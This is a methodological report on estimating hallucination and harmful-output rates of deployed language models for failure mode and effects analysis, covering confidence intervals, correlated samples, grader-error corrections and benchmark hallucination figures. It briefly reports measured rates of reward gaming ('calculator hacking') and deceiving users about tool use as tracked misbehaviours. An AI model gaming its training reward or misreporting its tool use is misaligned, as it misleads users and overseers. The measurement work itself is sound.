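# Estimating how often deployed language models hallucinate or produce harmful output

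## What an occurrence rating measures and what counts as a failure

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding the weak points of a product or process before they cause harm. A team lists the ways each part can fail, works out the causes and effects, and rates each failure for severity, occurrence and detection. Car makers and hospitals use FMEA, and safety engineers also apply it to products that contain a large language model. The occurrence rating is an ordinal number, usually from 1 to 10, that ranks how often a failure or its cause arises.

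Take an assistant that answers billing questions for an online shop by looking up the shop's policy documents. One entry in its FMEA might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a refund deadline of 30 days when the policy allows 14 | The search step returns no policy document and the model answers anyway | A customer misses the deadline and loses the money | 6 | 4 | 8 |

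Higher numbers are worse for all three ratings, so a detection rating of 8 means that the error would probably go undetected. Many teams multiply the three ratings to decide which failures to fix first; here the product is 192. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, did this for software that analyses medical scans. They gave a wrong prediction from a non-robust model a severity of 8, an occurrence of 3 and a detection rating of 10, for a product of 240, while the product for a hardware failure was only 5. They did not base the occurrence rating of 3 on a measured rate. They assumed that nobody was attacking the system and that the scans were of the kind the model was designed to handle.

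Older industries usually have firmer evidence for a rating. In Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain*, the FMEA specialist Carl Carlson says a team should consider the field history of similar items, the controls that already prevent the failure, and how new the design is. An engineer who expects the wrong fluid to disable one power steering pump in 2,000 can find that rate on a published scale and enter a 5, though Carlson regards such figures as guidelines for a subjective judgement. Most FMEA standards rate the cause of a failure, because different causes need different repairs. For example, a brake cable can break from corrosion or from fatigue, and a better alloy may fix only one of them.

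A language model has a short field history because its developer may replace it within months. Raters also need to decide in advance how to treat preventive controls. Carlson counts them as an input to the rating, so the relevant rate is that of the whole service with its filters on. Mercolli and colleagues follow a procedure that leaves existing quality measures out of the first round, so the relevant rate there is the one without those measures.

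One reader of Carlson's article argued that software bugs should always score 10, because a program that follows the same path will fail in the same way every time. Carlson replied that the rating measures how likely the failure and its cause are to occur during the product's life. Even if a bug always causes a failure on a given path, nobody knows how often users will take that path. Language models add another source of chance, because the same input can produce a good response one time and a bad one the next.

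### Why the same prompt can pass and then fail

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of only four tokens. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

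A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score u by the temperature τ before computing the probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are the ones above. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four tokens are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token is chosen every time. In principle this produces the same text on each run, although deployed services do not always return identical text.

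The engineer may not be able to choose the temperature. *Options and Reasoning Effort*, part of the documentation for the web framework Nette, warns that the newest Claude models, and OpenAI's from GPT-5.1 on, return an error when a developer sends a temperature. Gemini ignores the setting without notice, as does DeepSeek when it is reasoning. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the sampling parameters as removed. The provider fixes the sampling behaviour of such models.

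Suppose the billing assistant has generated "You can claim a refund within" and the next token is "14" with probability 0.97 and "30" with probability 0.03. Out of every hundred customers who ask exactly the same question, about three will get the wrong deadline. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so the rest of the response continues from whichever number the assistant generated.

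A prompt's per-query failure probability, p(x), is the chance that it yields a failing response under fixed settings. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability and define it as the share of all possible model responses to prompt x that show the behaviour being studied. They found many prompts for which it was small but above zero, often under 0.01, including some hostile prompts that the model refused most of the time. A prompt with p(x) = 0.01 has a 99% chance of passing a single test, but if a thousand users send it, about ten will see the failure.

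p(x) can be near 0 or 1 even when the wording changes from run to run. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of one author's doctoral dissertation, gave three different titles, all wrong.

### What counts as a hallucination or a harmful output

"Hallucination" has two established meanings. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that researchers in machine translation first used the word for translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word also came to mean fluent but false statements about the world. In this report, hallucination means output that is presented as sound but is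 either factually false or unsupported by the source the model was given.

The number of hallucinations counted depends on whether an annotator checks the response against the source or against the world. Suppose a user supplies the sentence "Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859" and asks for a description of the book. The model responds that Darwin published it in 1859 with John Murray of London, and that the first edition ran to 900 pages. The source supports the author and the date, but doesn't mention the publisher or the page count. Murray was the publisher, but the page count is false, since the first edition had about 500 pages. An annotator who checks against the source finds two hallucinated claims, while one who checks against the world finds only the page count. If the response had left out the page count, it would be correct when checked against the world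 but would still contain a hallucination when checked against the source.

*HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark with a fixed set of test questions, counts a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an error but not a hallucination, because the model has not presented it as fact. If the model had said that it was unsure of the page count, the figure of 900 pages would not count as a hallucination. A wrong answer that only uses a phrase such as "many people believe" still would.

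Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much a hallucination rate changes with the definition used. They took 300 questions from three public datasets, collected answers from three small open-weight models, and had a person label all 900 answers for factual correctness. The person marked about 45% as hallucinated. GPT-5.4 marked about 86% when told to check whether the short reference answers supported each answer, but 48% when told to look for contradictions and false details. The same change in instructions moved Claude Opus 4.7's rate only from 49% to 44%, so the effect of the wording also depends on the model doing the labelling. The sample was built to compare labelling methods and can't show how often models hallucinate in use, but the results do show that a reported rate means little unless its criterion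 is also given.

The natural test for the billing assistant is whether the shop's documents support its answer, since a deadline that is common elsewhere is still wrong if this shop does not offer it. Valjakka and colleagues also allow this test for summaries and for systems that answer from retrieved documents. For general questions without a source, the test is usually whether the answer is true of the world. The two tests can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model that responds that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. They propose that every evaluation state what it treats as true and which source prevails in a conflict, which seems a sensible minimum for an FMEA as well.

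Harmful output raises a similar problem, because no reference answer exists. It means output that a stated policy classes as dangerous, abusive or otherwise disallowed, so the rate depends on the policy. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Some were disallowed content, such as sexual material, and others were actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use. A second model labelled responses for each category under fixed instructions. A cruder test can be enough for some purposes. In one measure of dangerous chemical instructions, Jones and colleagues checked whether a key ingredient appeared anywhere in the output, though this test would also count a warning that names the ingredient as a failure.

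None of these definitions accounts for how severe a failure is. In an example from *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a wrong publication date and an invented court opinion each add one to an error count. The remedy in an FMEA is to list them as separate failure modes, each with its own severity and occurrence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of model-written clinical notes. They marked 1.47% as hallucinated and judged 44% of those significant for the patient's care. The occurrence is therefore roughly 0.65% of sentences for the serious failure mode and 0.82% for the minor one.

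### From one prompt to a failure rate

An occurrence rating needs a figure for all the prompts a product receives. The failure rate is the average of the per-query failure probability over the prompt distribution D, the mix of prompts and conversation histories in a given setting:

failure rate = Σₓ D(x) · p(x)

D(x) is the share of traffic that prompt x makes up, and the sum runs over all prompts. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) starts from the same average in conventional software engineering. A conventional program either fails on a given input or does not, so its failure probability p(x) is 0 or 1, whereas a language model's can be any value from 0 to 1.

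The formula shows why a count of failing prompts is a poor substitute for a rate. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Similarly, a tester who finds a hundred prompts that break a model learns little about the model's occurrence rating without knowing how often users send similar prompts.

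Five things determine the result, and a change in any of them can make an old figure obsolete:

- The prompt distribution. Zhao cites scores for GPT-4o of 90.9% and 55.2% on two sets of reading questions. If nine tenths of the traffic resembled the easier set, the weighted failure rate would be about 13%; with the proportions reversed it would be about 41%. The way users phrase and format a request belongs to the distribution as well. Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao also cites, found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points for one Llama model between prompt formats with the same meaning.
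- The model version. Developers update models behind an unchanged product name, and Chen and colleagues documented substantial differences between ChatGPT versions only months apart.
- The sampling settings, including temperature where the deployer can set it.
- The system prompt and tools. A system prompt is a text that the deployer places before every user's message, so two products can give one model different inputs for the same question. Document search, output filters and the routing of requests between models also affect what the user finally sees.
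- The grader, meaning the person, classifier or language model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. A stricter grader raises the measured rate even though the users' experience is the same.

A rate also needs a unit of exposure, the thing it is counted per. Conventional FMEA often takes the design life of the product. For language models the choice is wider:

- Per claim or sentence: the 1.47% of sentences in the clinical notes.
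- Per response: Williams and colleagues measured "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses.
- Per conversation: Zhao sketches a requirement that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations.
- Per user: the share of the shop's customers who receive at least one wrong deadline in a year.
- Per period of time: the number of privacy breaches per thousand hours of service.

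Converting one of these figures into another requires knowing how much people use the product and whether failures cluster. The evidence for them comes from benchmarks, comparisons across languages, repeated sampling, red-team tests (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output), replayed conversations, live traffic and user complaints.

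## What a finite sample and an imperfect grader can establish

A team can test only some of the prompts that a product receives. Suppose the developers of the billing assistant draw 10,000 customer questions at random, run each one once and find 10 wrong answers, an observed rate of 0.1%. Another 10,000 questions might have given 6 wrong answers or 15, and whoever checked the answers may have made mistakes. Both kinds of error limit how low a rate the developers can claim.

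### Confidence intervals and the 3/n rule

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. For 10 failures in 10,000 independent responses, the interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, 10 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the top, 10 or fewer would be equally rare.

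The usual shortcut takes the observed rate r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). Here it gives 0.04% to 0.16%, which is too low at both ends. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the shortcut for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. It is also inaccurate in larger samples when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a test in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a failure. The exact interval is 0.33% to 3.09%, while the shortcut gives 0.03% to 2.41%.

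With no failures at all, the shortcut gives a standard error of zero, as if the developers had proved the product perfect. A better limit comes from asking how high the true rate F could be before a clean sample became implausible. The chance that n independent responses all pass is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for F gives

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Ten thousand responses without a failure therefore support a claim of "below 0.03%". This is a one-sided limit; the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 3.7/n. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same arithmetic to 100,000 regenerated chat responses: a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

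The table gives the number of independent responses needed for three claims. The last column gives the number needed to measure a given rate to within about 20% of its value, which takes roughly 100 observed failures.

| Claim about the failure rate | Responses needed if none fail | Responses needed if one fails | Responses needed to measure the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 10,000 |
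| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 1 million |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.75 million | 100 million |

A team that plans for the "none fail" column needs a true failure rate well below the limit it wants to claim. If the true rate is half that limit, a sample of that size has only a 22% chance of containing no failures. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. For the claim in the bottom row, plain sampling is too expensive for most teams. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses importance sampling, a method for estimating the probability of rare events, and draws its samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model.

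Ruling out a failure that nobody has thought of takes even more data. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 ChatGPT responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The lowest rate they could rule out was 0.00286%, or about 20 expected occurrences, whereas 3/n would have given 0.0004%. For a point estimate of the rate of a category seen K times in n responses, they used (K + ½)/(n + 1), which stays above zero when K is zero. With no occurrences in 700,000 responses, this gives 0.00007%, which is a sixth of the 3/n limit and too low to use as an upper bound.

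### Why 100 samples from each of 10 prompts are not 1,000 observations

All these figures assume independent responses. Suppose the developers instead write 10 questions and run each one 100 times. One question fails every time and the other nine never do. If the developers count this as 100 failures in 1,000 responses, they get an interval of 8% to 12%. But they have tested only 10 questions, and one failure in 10 gives an interval of 0.3% to 45%.

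Most prompts are less extreme, and the correlation ρ measures how alike the responses to one prompt are. If the per-query failure probability p(x) varies between prompts around an average of F, then

ρ = Var[p(x)] / (F(1 − F))

It is 0 if every prompt is equally likely to fail, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. Adding up m responses to one prompt gives m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, each ρ times as large. The variance is therefore larger than for independent responses by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

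design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 20.8, so the 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. More repeats would hardly help, because the effective sample size for 10 prompts at this correlation cannot exceed 10/ρ = 50. Running 1,000 different prompts once each would give an effective sample size of 1,000. If none of the 1,000 repeated responses had failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 6%, compared with 0.3% for independent responses.

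A correlation of 0.2 is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, used 2,400 answers from four models, 20 for each of 120 prompts. The correlation was 0.258, so the answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Gemini models, 8,830 responses to 350 prompts had a correlation of 0.171 and were equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses, so the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. Repeated runs of the same coding task are more alike, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026). At those values, the 1,000 billing responses would be equivalent to between 11 and 17 independent ones.

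Ten prompts are also too few to estimate ρ well. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites statistical work showing that the standard corrections for clustering understate standard errors when there are few clusters. Using different prompts does not fully solve the problem, because the prompts may be related. Fifty rewordings of one refund question, for example, provide an amount of information closer to that of one prompt than of fifty independent prompts. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) reports that prompts in widely used benchmarks also depend on one another.

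Repeats are more informative in two cases. If the product offers customers only ten fixed questions, the 1,000 responses count as 1,000 observations and cover every question it can receive, as long as the developers weight each question by how often customers choose it. When two models answer the same prompts, the shared prompts make the comparison more precise.

Published figures don't always allow the correction. In the test where 4 of 328 prompts failed, the developer sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts failed. One of the four failed in about half of its samples. We can't work out the failure rate per response, which is the rate users experience, from the number of failing prompts.

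### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Few teams can pay people to read 100,000 responses, so a language model usually does the grading. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of sound responses that it passes. The flagged rate q is made up of real failures that the grader caught and sound responses that it flagged by mistake:

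q = F · Se + (1 − F)(1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms in F gives q = F(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and therefore

F = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. It assumes that the grader does better than guessing, so that the denominator is above zero.

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99.7% specificity flags 0.5% of the assistant's responses. The corrected failure rate is (0.005 − 0.003)/(0.8 − 0.003), or about 0.25%. Out of 100,000 responses, about 250 are real failures, and the grader flags 200 of them. It also flags 0.3% of the 99,750 sound responses, or about 300, so most of its flags are wrong.

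The problem gets worse as failures become rarer, because the number of false flags hardly changes:

| True failure rate | Real failures flagged per 100,000 | Sound responses flagged per 100,000 | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 297 | 1.10% | 73% |
| 0.25% | 200 | 299 | 0.50% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 300 | 0.38% | 21% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 300 | 0.31% | 3% |
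| 0.001% | 0.8 | 300 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

Reducing the true failure rate a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%, lowers the flagged rate only from 0.38% to 0.30%. Above a true rate of about 1.5%, this grader's missed failures outnumber its false alarms, so the flagged rate understates the true rate.

The correction depends heavily on the specificity, which the team has to estimate as well. If the specificity were 99.5% instead of 99.7%, the same flagged rate would give a corrected failure rate of zero. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. For n machine-graded responses, plus a human-labelled set of h₀ sound responses and h₁ failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

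[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − F)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/h₀ + F² · Se(1 − Se)/h₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 100,000 graded responses, 1,000 labelled sound responses and 100 labelled failures, the specificity term makes up about 98% of the variance in the billing example. The standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate of 0.25%. Labelling more sound responses would reduce the standard error, but grading another million responses would barely change it.

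In simulations with 1,000 graded and 200 labelled responses, Lee and colleagues found that intervals based on raw grades almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the grader's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

Clustering and grader error can occur together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers made similar points, and accounted for both problems by simulation. Each of the 10,000 rounds redrew whole papers at random, redrew the sensitivity and specificity within their sampling error, and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. A team testing the billing assistant could do the same with prompts or conversations in place of papers.

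### How accurate language-model graders are

The same GPT-5.4 grader correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. That is accurate enough to estimate the rate of something that happens in a third of cases. But for a failure that occurs in 0.25% of cases, a grader with the same error rates would produce about fifteen false flags for every correct one. The 94 dissimilar pairs are also too few to estimate the specificity precisely, since 3 errors are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from 0.7% to 9%.

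Graders of harmful output can be less specific. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compares a grader with people who labelled 500 responses without seeing its verdicts. The grader missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, often because of the topic rather than the content. If a model produced no unsafe output on these requests, this grader would still report a rate of about 14%. The paper treats its machine-graded rates as upper bounds, which is reasonable on average if the true rate is below about 89%. Specificity depends on the prompts, so the 14% should not be applied to a billing assistant, whose customers rarely raise dangerous topics. A team has to measure specificity on its own traffic.

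Graders do worst on responses to deliberate attacks. One grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged 6,642 responses to hostile prompts as harmful. When people labelled these responses for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), they found only 1,437, or 22%, harmful, by the paper's counts (its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Four other graders then judged a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average did little better than guessing. The HarmBench grader's accuracy, for example, was 45% on one model's responses to unmodified harmful requests and 58% on another's.

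Because the sample leaves out the plain refusals that StrongREJECT had passed, these accuracies are lower than the graders would achieve on a full set of responses, and the sample can't be used to calculate StrongREJECT's specificity. But the 22% does show how far a reported attack success rate, the share of hostile prompts that produce a harmful output, can be inflated. The risk is greatest when an attack tries thousands of variations and stops at the first flag. With a false-positive rate of 0.3%, a thousand harmless responses have a 95% chance of producing at least one flag. The paper multiplies the reported success rate by the share of flags that were real. After this correction, the attack that had looked strongest in one comparison became the weakest. Comparisons across languages use a related correction that also divides by the share of real failures the grader caught.

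Asking the same grader to rate an item again adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, combining different graders did not solve the problem either, as they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

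Human labels contain errors as well. *Coin Flip* reports that its researchers agreed with 95% of the 90 purchased labels they reviewed. An error rate of a few per cent matters little when a fifth of the responses are harmful, but if only 0.25% were harmful, the labeling errors would outnumber the harmful responses. When failures are rare, a second person should check every response that the first marks as a failure.

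### Combining a few human labels with many machine grades

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The team takes the flagged rate from the large machine-graded set, then subtracts the grader's average error on a random sample that people have also labelled:

estimated F = flagged rate in the large set − (flagged rate − human failure rate) in the labelled sample

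Suppose the grader flags 0.5% of a million billing responses. People label a random 10,000 of them and find 25 failures, while the grader flagged 50 of the same 10,000. The grader's rate is 0.25 percentage points too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate for the full million is 0.25%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human failure rate and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the two flagged rates:

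estimated F = human failure rate + λ(flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The best value depends on how closely the grader's flags follow the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no grades. Their formulas give these standard errors for the billing example:

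| Method, with 10,000 human labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.050 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 0.074 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.059 |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.4 | 0.041 |

Two of the three methods that use a million machine grades are less precise than using the human labels alone. PPI++ helps, but only as much as raising the number of human labels to about 14,600. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, on people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. With the sensitivity and specificity correction, none of the graders gave a more precise estimate than a direct human evaluation using the same labels. GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate on an easier set of comparisons.

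Researchers disagree about which method is safer when conditions change. Lee and colleagues prefer the sensitivity and specificity correction because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it remains valid when the labelled sample and the product have different failure rates, as long as the grader's error rates on sound and failing responses stay the same. But those error rates often change when the model does, as Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with two small models answering biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for guessing, was 0.38 when Mistral Large graded Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. PPI++,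 with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

Fiedler's result is more worrying for an occurrence rating because developers replace models often. The safest course is to label responses from the current model in the current product and label a new sample when the model changes.

A random sample of 10,000 responses would contain only about 25 failures, so a team can learn more per label by checking every response the grader flags and a random sample of the rest. Out of 100,000 billing responses, people would check all 500 that the grader flagged and find about 200 real failures. They would then check 6,000 of the 99,500 unflagged responses and expect to find about three more, which implies that the grader missed roughly 50. Allowing for chance in how many failures the sample of 6,000 contains, the overall failure rate lies between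 about 0.21% and 0.35%. This takes 6,500 labels and gives a slightly narrower range than PPI++ does with 10,000. The team should settle the labelling plan in advance because, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out, most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier labels do not influence which responses people label next.

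## Benchmark hallucination rates by task and domain

Most published hallucination rates come from benchmarks, which give every model the same prompts and grade the responses by the same rule. The results are a fair guide to which model makes fewer errors on those prompts, but the prompts may not resemble what customers send. Most of the figures a safety team will find come from short factual questions, long answers graded claim by claim, or summaries checked against a source document.

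### Short factual questions

Short-answer benchmarks use questions with one undisputed answer, such as the year a court decided a case. The model answers each question, usually without web access. A grader compares the answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Some benchmarks add a category for partly correct answers. The error rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of questions.

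In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its small models on its own benchmark, SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) designed AA-Omniscience to penalise guessing. A correct answer scores +1, an incorrect one −1 and a refusal to guess 0, and the total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions on business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Each model answers every question once, without tools.

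The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question that the model got right. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59%, from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), therefore doesn't mean that 59% of its answers were wrong. It means that when the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time. To get the share of all questions answered wrongly, multiply the rate by the share of questions not answered correctly:

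share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, so the model answered between 4% and 5% of all questions wrongly (0.42 × 0.11). The article gives Claude Opus 5.5 a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 48. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Opus's accuracy must be about 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so its accuracy is between Opus's 65% and the 77% that Fable reaches at a lower effort setting.

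| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Published "hallucination rate" | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 65–77% | 59% | 14–21% | 15–24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 4–5% | 7% |
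| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

Fable's rate in the table is derived from its accuracy and its net score of 67. The rate is higher than Opus's, even though Fable gave fewer wrong answers. Fable answered more questions correctly, which left fewer to guess on, but it guessed on a larger share of those that remained.

The right column for an FMEA depends on the failure mode. For "the assistant gives a customer a false answer", the occurrence rating should use the share of all questions. The last column is more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer the model has given. Neither column shows that Gemini 4 Argon left about half the questions unanswered or only partly answered, compared with 9% for Fable. A customer who gets no answer may have to phone the shop, so a team should list unanswered questions as a separate failure mode.

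With 3,000 different questions, sampling error is modest. Carbon's 11% is based on the roughly 1,260 questions it did not answer correctly, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 13%. Changes to the benchmark can matter more. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% on the previous set of questions, meaning it gave wrong answers to 7% to 8% of all questions. A month later, its hallucination rate on the new set was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%.

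Artificial Analysis (2026) made the new set by removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones, and revising ambiguous or erroneous ones. The revisions may explain the difference between the two models. A model that answers only when it is sure makes few real mistakes, so faulty reference answers could account for many of its recorded errors. A few faulty questions hardly affect the rate of a model that guesses freely, because it makes so many real mistakes.

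Hallucination rates also depend on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort but 4% at medium. Developers do not always publish the figure for the setting that a customer will use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a disclaimer that its scores were "the maximum at any effort" (Fortune, 2026). Two Stanford researchers told Fortune that the model's system card, the developer's description of its tests, did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run them. A team that plans to run a model at low effort to save money needs a rate measured at low effort.

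### Long answers checked claim by claim

A paragraph can be right in most respects and wrong in one, so a single mark for the whole response would lose information. FActScore, a benchmark that Min and colleagues published in 2023, deals with this in four steps:

1. The model writes a short biography of a named person.
2. A language model splits the biography into separate claims.
3. A grader looks up each claim in a reference source, originally Wikipedia.
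4. The number of unsupported claims divided by the number of claims gives the rate.

Suppose a model outputs "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics." That sentence contains four claims: the place of birth, the year, the number of prizes and the field. The last is false, because Curie's second prize was in chemistry, so the hallucination rate is 25%. Adding that Curie was a scientist and that she worked in France would lower the rate to 17% without correcting the error. A model can thus lower its rate by padding its answers with safe claims, or by leaving out low-confidence details, which may be the ones the user wanted.

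LongFact, from Google DeepMind, extends the method to other subjects. Half of its prompts are about concepts and half are about particular objects, such as people, places and events. The grader checks the claims with a search engine because no single reference work covers them all.

In 2025 OpenAI ran both benchmarks on models that could browse the web. With browsing switched off, OpenAI obtained much higher rates on some of the same prompts:

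| Share of claims that were wrong | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing | gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | gpt-5-thinking, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

OpenAI has replaced both o3 and o4-mini several times since, so the figures don't show how a current model would score. Browsing cut o3's error rate by about three quarters on biographies but by only a quarter on concepts. With browsing, o4-mini's error rate fell from 37.7% to 5.1% on biographies but rose slightly on concepts, from 2.3% to 3.1%. A model can explain photosynthesis from the many descriptions in its training data, whereas the career of a minor politician may appear there once or not at all.

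A hallucination rate per claim can be much lower than the rate per response. Suppose each response contains 30 claims and 1% of all claims are wrong. If errors occur independently, about 26% of responses (1 − 0.99³⁰) will contain at least one. If the errors are all concentrated in a few responses, the share could be as low as 1%. A team that rates occurrence per conversation therefore cannot use a per-claim rate until it knows how many claims each response contains and how much the errors cluster.

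### Summaries checked against their source

In a summarization benchmark, the model must summarize a document without using any other information. A grader then looks for statements in the summary that the document does not support. The model doesn't need to know anything about the subject, so the result depends on how faithfully it sticks to the text.

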